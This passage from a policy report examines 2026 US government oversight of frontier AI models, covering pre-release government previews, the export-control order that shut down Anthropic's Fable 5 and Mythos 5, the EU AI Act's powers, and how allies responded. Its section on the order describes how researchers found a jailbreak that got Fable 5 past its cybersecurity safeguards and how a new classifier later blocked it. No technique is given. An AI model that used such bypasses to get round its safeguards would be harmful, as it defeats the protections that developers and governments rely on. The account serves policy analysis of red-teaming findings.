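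American developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a review that could slow them down, but Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Companies that publish weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

### Access for allies

The June order does not specify whether a trusted partner must be American. Allied governments discussed the question within two weeks, because export controls had just barred their citizens from using Anthropic's models. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Reuters, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources who said that leaders at the G7 summit in Evian, France, discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use advanced US models despite the ban.

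The talks were mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. A diplomat quoted in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* said that the partners could be countries or companies. If Germany were a partner, a small German hospital might also get access, whereas a list of companies would probably favour large firms with offices in Washington.

On the last day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a session on access to frontier models, according to the G7 Research Group. In a joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how such models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The partners scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

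The allies soon regained some access, though there was no scheme for granting it. The United States lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic and the administration continued the plan to extend Glasswing to organisations abroad. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

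In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, which cites a Politico report that a British official confirmed. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, but also gave a reason unrelated to safety, "Because they're American companies".

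Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. AISI had typically examined new models before their public release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that it would not get to test these models until US agencies had finished.

AISI could presumably still use the models that went on general sale, but it lost the chance to find problems before launch, when the developer can fix them without disrupting customers. In its early test of Fable 5, for example, AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Securing American systems first is a valid reason for delay, since every additional organisation with early access is another possible source of leaks, but it is a weaker reason for launching a model to the public before a close ally's testers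 have seen it.

### The European Union's published powers

The European Union's AI Act also gives officials legal powers to examine advanced models. These powers were due to become enforceable on 2 August 2026, within a day or so of the deadline for the American framework.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information it needs to check whether the provider of a general-purpose model is complying with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. If the information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The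 Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

| | US framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above a classified threshold | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risks |
| Published numerical threshold | None | 10²⁵ training operations, above which the Act presumes systemic risk |
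| Open-weight models | Excluded | Subject to both powers |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | When the Commission asks, with no fixed review before release |
| If the developer refuses | No official penalty | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| First users | Developer and government choose together | Developer chooses |

A European developer can learn from the Act what officials may demand and can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but an American developer outside the August briefings cannot find out what the review involves. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the US approach as comparatively light-touch because the European duties are binding. That was a fair reading of the order in June, but it became harder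 to defend after the GPT-5.6 preview, when a nominally voluntary request delayed a product for nearly two weeks. The EU's binding powers do not require anyone to wait for approval.

One weakness of the European approach is that training computation is a rough measure of danger. A direct test of hacking ability should better predict whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems. Articles 91 and 92 also don't give defenders time to prepare before a model's release. A company could start selling a strong hacking model in Paris before the Commission asks its first questions.

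The American government has good reason to keep its test questions secret. If they became public, developers could train on them, and the questions might reveal which weaknesses worry the NSA. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework. The government could publish what the tests measure, who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can contest the result without revealing the questions.

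### What a short preview can achieve

Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Asking for near-final versions also makes it less likely that officials will test a model that differs from the one the company sells. Government testers may know things that no company does, such as which public systems still run software with unpatched flaws.

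Whether the preview also helps defenders depends on what officials do with the model. The earlier calculation, which uses invented numbers, illustrates the difference. Suppose attackers will have an equally capable model four months after the government's preview begins, whatever Washington does. If the government's experts spend the first month searching widely used software for flaws, defenders have the full four months and fix about 53% of flaws in time. If officials only test the safeguards, the search starts a month later, when the partners get the model, and the share falls to 39%. OpenAI's complaint that the process kept tools from cyber defenders is strongest in the second case.

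Sacks objected to the delays on competitive grounds. When the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, he wrote that the country would depart from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Three weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely matched GPT-5.6 and Fable. A delay of 13 days is small next to the lags measured in 2026. But a full 30-day preview followed by another 13 days for partners would total 43 days, about two-thirds of the 64-day lead that closed models held when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

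### Secrecy, favouritism and pressure

Critics from different political camps have objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that only the companies know what the rules are.

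Early access is valuable, so whoever grants it can do favours. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes a scenario in which the government names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the think tank gives no example of a partner chosen as a favour. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says that the administration is not "picking winners and losers". Without published criteria and a list of partners, outsiders cannot check whether partners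 are chosen as favours.

Before the government became involved, companies chose early users with no outside appeal, and they also favoured large American firms. Unlike those companies, the government also awards contracts, enforces export law and investigates companies. Levi and colleagues advised developers that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but that developers who stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

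It is unclear how much pressure OpenAI felt. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic, imposed two weeks before the preview, were an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing is consistent with this, and OpenAI said it would have preferred a different process. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models. OpenAI also had its own reason to cooperate, because an attack using GPT-5.6 in its first weeks would have hurt the company badly.

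The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would give oversight to a civilian agency instead of the national security services. Either change would make the government's role formally more coercive than it is under the June order. It would also give developers and rejected customers a published rule and a place to contest how officials apply it, which the order does not provide.

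## The June 2026 export control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The preview scheme relies, at least formally, on companies' consent. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order creating the scheme, the Commerce Department used a power that requires no consent to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company ended up switching both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days after imposing them, before any court had decided whether they were legal.

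### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times beforehand, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards were supposed to block, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday during a White House call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other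 companies also called senior officials.

At 1 pm on Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter's main requirement was that Anthropic get a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff.

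Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". By about 10 pm it had shut off both models for all customers, though its other models stayed available.

The company's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, report that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day.

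### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government has not published its evidence, and its account comes mostly from anonymous officials and David Sacks's posts on X. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access, but had dismissed the finding as isolated.

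Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When Anthropic later tested this, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Its first statement did not mention that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could demonstrate the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

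Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak produced is better supported. It named the models it tested, although it ran the tests itself and chose to show Moussouris the report. But its results don't show how much a skilled attacker could have obtained with more time. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so officials could reasonably worry more about a small flaw in its safeguards than about the same flaw in a weaker model's. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, which makes that worry less pressing but doesn't remove it.

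The accounts of the refusal are easier to reconcile. Both sides agree that Anthropic left the models running on Friday afternoon. An official said the administration spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5, while Anthropic's side said the 90-minute deadline came with no earlier warning and no details of the threat. Anthropic already knew about Amazon's finding, but it may not have known that the government considered it an emergency.

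The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted partners already used that model without cybersecurity filters, so they didn't need to get around Fable's safeguards. A dispute over who those partners were may explain it better. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 new organisations for Mythos, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If the main worry was foreign access to Mythos, it makes sense that Mythos 5 came back first and only for American organisations.

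Others suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. (The two sides were still fighting over the label in court that autumn, when a divided appeals panel allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.) Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which weakens the claim that officials cared only about Anthropic, although Anthropic had received an order with penalties rather than a request.

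### A private letter with worldwide reach

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment period that usually precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers, and public restrictions often follow.

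The letter cites two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- 50 U.S.C. 4817, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. 744.22, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

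An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Section 4817 also sets out a process for identifying such technologies, which includes public notice and consultation between agencies. It is unclear whether Commerce followed it.

The military intelligence provision is a poor match for an order against all foreigners. A risk that Chinese spies will use Fable 5 is a good reason to refuse it to Chinese customers and anyone likely to pass it on to them, but a much weaker reason to refuse it to a Canadian hospital. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for justifying a worldwide requirement on that basis. The government could reply that a narrower ban would be easy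 to evade by sharing accounts or forwarding answers, but Americans can share accounts as easily as Canadians can, and Anthropic already refused service to China and Russia.

Commerce had a less arbitrary option in 0Y521, a temporary category on the BIS control list for sensitive items that BIS has not yet classified. Mayer Brown suggests that a published 0Y521 entry could have set a technical threshold for every developer. The existing entry for model weights, 4E091, was still in the regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it.

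### What Anthropic was supposed to have exported

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border. Export law therefore applies only if something in that exchange counts as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers three candidates: the model's weights, particular answers, and any use of the model.

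Existing export law applies most clearly to model weights. Someone who has the weights has the technology itself, so giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is probably a deemed export. But customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control limited to weights would apply mainly to Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers the company needed to repair its safeguards. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule would also make it harder for US laboratories to recruit abroad over the long term. On 26 June, Commerce gave up part of this control by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions.

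A control on particular answers would target the danger more directly. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a working attack program might qualify. On this theory, Anthropic would need a licence to give a foreign user that program, but not to help the same person write a cover letter. But Lutnick's letter restricted whole models, without listing forbidden kinds of answers or identifying the controlled items those answers would help someone develop. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

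Only the third theory, that any use of the model is an export, covers everyone the order excluded. It also departs furthest from BIS's long-standing position on cloud software, which the agency set out in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether using a model could count as a "release" of technology, which the deemed export rule requires. In 2016 BIS wrote that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone chatting with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The distinction between actual and potential access is also a problem for the theory that a model's answers release technology, since an answer the model has not yet given is only potentially available.

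Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation lets customers extract some of the technology from a model's answers alone, as Anthropic itself has complained. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to an approximation of the source code, but the rule on deemed exports still excludes object code. If the possibility of such laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release of technology, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat one. The comparison is most useful for foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion it relies on comes from the rule on deemed exports. Distillation also takes many questions, so it would better justify limiting suspicious bulk use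 than banning a single question from a Canadian.

The three theories would treat the following people differently:

| User of Fable 5 | Weights | Dangerous answers | Any use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer at Anthropic, on a work visa, who handles the weights | Covered | Only for dangerous answers | Covered |
| Canadian developer building legal software from Canada | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
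| French student in California who obtains a working attack program | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| US citizen in Texas who obtains the same program | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least "facially plausible", but was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because US courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The published text supports Bullock's more sceptical view because it shows that Commerce restricted access to the models themselves, where the legal argument for control is weakest.

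Treasury sanctions would not have been an easy substitute. They already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the law behind them bars the government from controlling "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that the Commerce Department can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act. The order seems to depend on Commerce already having that power.

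The bill's supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips through the cloud. Representative Bill Huizenga summarized their position as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing export controls did not apply to remote access.

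The bill covers any item under US export jurisdiction that a foreign person uses over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That could include AI models as well as rented chips. One cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the definition applied only to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but the bill contains no such limit. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

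Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the authority it used in June. That evidence is not conclusive, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt, and a court would interpret the law in force, not a bill that has passed only one chamber. Still, the members of both parties who spoke for the bill described remote access as a gap in the law. On 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's letter, two other members introduced a Cloud Security Act on similar grounds, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The act would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce.

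The Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. The House version went to the Senate Banking Committee, as did a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025. In December 2026 Senator Jim Banks said that the annual defence bill contained export control legislation from McCormick and others, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). It is unclear whether that legislation includes the remote access provisions. BIS's November rule on rented chips mostly avoids the legal question because it controls the shipment of hardware to a data centre, which is plainly an export.

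### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The San Jose company makes drafting and case management software for lawyers and was building Fable 5 into its products. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

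Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and that Fable's answers were informational materials. The court never ruled on these arguments because Legion dropped the case after access returned. Legion had little left to ask for by then, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Courts may have trouble reviewing other orders too if they end as quickly.

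On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether it had followed the process in section 4817, and who could restore access and by what criteria. They requested an answer by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, but it is unclear whether they received one.

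### The trouble with checking nationality

Nationality is even harder to check than location, because requests from a Brazilian and an American in the same Chicago office look identical. A provider would need to see a passport or residence permit for each user, including every employee using a business account, and Commerce gave Anthropic no time to build such checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed them.

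The shutdown seriously disrupted the work of people whom nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Britain's AISI lost access while it was still evaluating the models. Defenders abroad who had recently joined Project Glasswing could not use Mythos 5, and American defenders also lost it for two weeks. They could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said the order affected no other models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off allied defenders and safety institutes leaves the United States less prepared for a shared crisis, such as a financial crash, because it weakens cooperation and the evidence available to everyone.

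The order added much less protection against the countries it supposedly targeted. Anthropic already barred customers in China and Russia, so the remaining users there relied on resellers or false identities, and they would also try to get around a nationality check. The R Street Institute points out that the order did not stop an American from questioning Fable 5 and sending the answers abroad. Most of the people it newly excluded were citizens of friendly countries.

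Nobody could misuse the models while they were off, which was some benefit if the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks believed. But that benefit came from the complete shutdown, which the order did not formally require. The eventual repair also applied to American and foreign users alike. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is right, it is hard to see why 18 days without the models were necessary.

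### What remains after the order

Besides a better classifier, the government gained promises from Anthropic to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune. Some of the promises extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government, but other developers could see that cooperation had come before access was restored. One person told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after this.

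When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A future Commerce Secretary could send a similar letter to another developer, and that developer would have no ruling or published standard to indicate what to expect.

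In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) describes two standards the government could adopt. One would restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not. The other would restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available. The first keeps controls rare, but officials would need to know what models around the world can do, and they might wait too long for proof. The second is easier to apply and could cover nearly every frontier model.

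The June order does not show which standard the government prefers. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos, which sounds like the first standard. But Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could produce everything yielded by the jailbreak that prompted the order. Under the first standard, that should have counted strongly against a shutdown.

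Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, at least by Anthropic's tests. Companies that sell models have an interest in a lenient scale, so the threshold for government action would be more credible if someone else set it. Anthropic says it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

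## How excluded countries and firms respond

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, but customers who lost access have reason to plan for another. After June 2026, a bank in Frankfurt, for example, had to consider that a letter from the US government could end its access to a model the same evening. It might therefore pay for a substitute it would otherwise have rejected as too expensive or not good enough.

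Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a second, weaker model ready costs the bank €300,000 a year, and that a shutdown would cost it €2 million without one. The second model is worth paying for if the bank puts the chance of a shutdown above 15% a year. If the June order raises the bank's estimate from 1% to 20%, its expected annual loss without a second model rises from €20,000 to €400,000, which is enough to justify buying one. The estimate won't fall back to 1% just because Washington lifted the order, so a short restriction can create lasting demand for substitutes.

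Excluded governments face the same choice as firms, but with more money involved. They can bargain for access, build their own models, adopt open-weight ones or restrict their own exports, and many do more than one of these.

### Weak encryption for foreigners

In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition. From 1992, companies could easily export software only if its keys, the secret numbers that unlock a message, were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit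 key in a public contest in three and a half hours.

Foreign companies sold the strong encryption that American companies could not export. Thawte, a South African firm founded in 1995, first offered a web server with full-strength encryption outside the United States. It then moved into certifying websites, and the American company VeriSign agreed in December 1999 to buy it for $575 million. That year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

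The United States dropped most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000, but web servers went on supporting the old export modes. In March 2015 researchers disclosed the FREAK attack, which made modern browsers and servers use the short keys of the 1990s. More than a third of servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, and the affected websites included those of the White House and the NSA. Breaking a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.

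Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a similar split in AI, with the United States keeping the most powerful versions and allies getting delayed, limited or revocable ones. The comparison with encryption is weakest on how hard it is to build a substitute. A few good programmers could turn published encryption methods into a product, but a frontier model needs a huge cluster of chips whose export Washington also controls. Old weaknesses are also less likely to persist in a hosted model, because the provider can retire a weak version everywhere at once, which nobody could do with weak encryption on millions of web servers.

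### Degraded GPS and Galileo

The United States also used to add a deliberate error to the civilian signals of its GPS satellites, which limited their accuracy to about 100 metres. Users found ways around this, such as corrections broadcast by the US Coast Guard that removed most of the error near the coast. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and accuracy improved to 20 metres or better.

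The European Commission proposed its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in February 1999, partly because a foreign military controlled GPS. European governments approved the project in March 2002, almost two years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. They could by then use an accurate signal for free, but they had no guarantee of keeping it. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal. Europe continued building Galileo, which began its first services in December 2016 and has cost more than €10 billion.

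It is hard to say how much the degraded GPS signal contributed to Europe's decision to build Galileo, because the project's supporters also wanted work for Europe's space industry. Delay also matters more in AI. Galileo was still useful when it began service in 2016 because finding a ship's position was much the same task as in 2000. A language model can look dated after six months, so its developer has to keep paying for successors.

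### Europe bargains for Mythos

The European Union first tried to negotiate. Unlike states that accept nuclear inspections, it had no treaty right to the technology it wanted, so it depended on what Anthropic and Washington would agree to. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it days later because of the export order. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the cut-off affected the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version.

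Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, but ENISA had to wait longer for Mythos 5. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had the model and was testing it. *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (BDM, 2026) reports that the negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The order was in force for only 18 of the roughly 90 days between its issue and the news that ENISA had Mythos 5.

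Some allies have more to bargain with. Chicago Policy Review points to the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and to the Gulf states' money and energy. These assets are hard to use as threats, since ASML and TSMC would lose sales if their governments held back deliveries. Chicago Policy Review also notes that the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the more it wants to reproduce that supplier's work at home.

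### National models, announced and existing

Plans for independence multiplied in 2026. RUSI describes two that became public around the time of the June order. The European Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a strategy for open-source software and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". (Thales UK belongs to a French group.)

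Neither announcement gave anyone a model to use. The EU act was a proposal that needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and the British companies were describing something they intended to design. The June order can't have prompted the EU package, because the Commission had been planning the act since at least April 2025, but the order may have made the package easier to defend in Parliament.

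In February 2025 the European Commission said it wanted to mobilise €20 billion for a handful of very large AI computing centres, and that September the French AI developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. By comparison, American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion of private investment in 2025, according to Chicago Policy Review. It argues that Europe has the wealth and the researchers, but lacks cheap energy, a single capital market, cloud companies as large as America's and a joint way of buying technology. Europe would also have to keep funding new generations of models.

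Other regions have set less ambitious goals and produced more results. RUSI lists Latam-GPT, which Chile's president announced in February 2026, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, UlizaLlama in Africa, Sarvam in India and Falcon in the Gulf, among others. Anyone has been able to download versions of Falcon since 2023. Several of these projects adapt another developer's open-weight model to local languages, as UlizaLlama does with Meta's Llama for Swahili. Such projects can serve people whom American companies neglect, and their owners keep a copy that nobody can switch off. But they do not replace Mythos for a team that needs to find flaws in a power grid's software.

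### Why people outside China use Chinese models

Downloading an open-weight model is the quickest way to replace a restricted one. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one company's automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times. RUSI also notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a more deliberate choice than a download.

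RUSI argues that American gatekeeping may push more countries towards open models, but the growth in their use so far probably has other causes. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models to lower prices and better performance since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in early 2025. R1 came out more than a year before Project Glasswing and the June order, so neither can have started the trend.

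Price and convenience also seem to drive the choices of customers who faced no restriction. Airbnb, an American company that could buy any US model, said in October 2025 that it relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. The savings can be very large, as AISI found in its hacking tests. In November 2025, Singapore released a Qwen version of SEA-LION, although Anthropic and OpenAI both served the country and earlier versions had used open models from Meta and Google. The programme chose Qwen from the models it could download and retrain because it suited the programme's languages.

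Customisability is harder to separate from access as a reason to download a model. A company that downloads one can retrain it on private records and keep those records on its own servers, which would be attractive even if Washington had never restricted anything. The copy also protects the company from a cut-off, and that protection became more valuable after 12 June. Better evidence that companies download models because they fear a cut-off would be a rise in downloads after the order among foreign companies that lost Fable 5, without a similar rise among American companies that got it back just as late but had less reason to fear another order.

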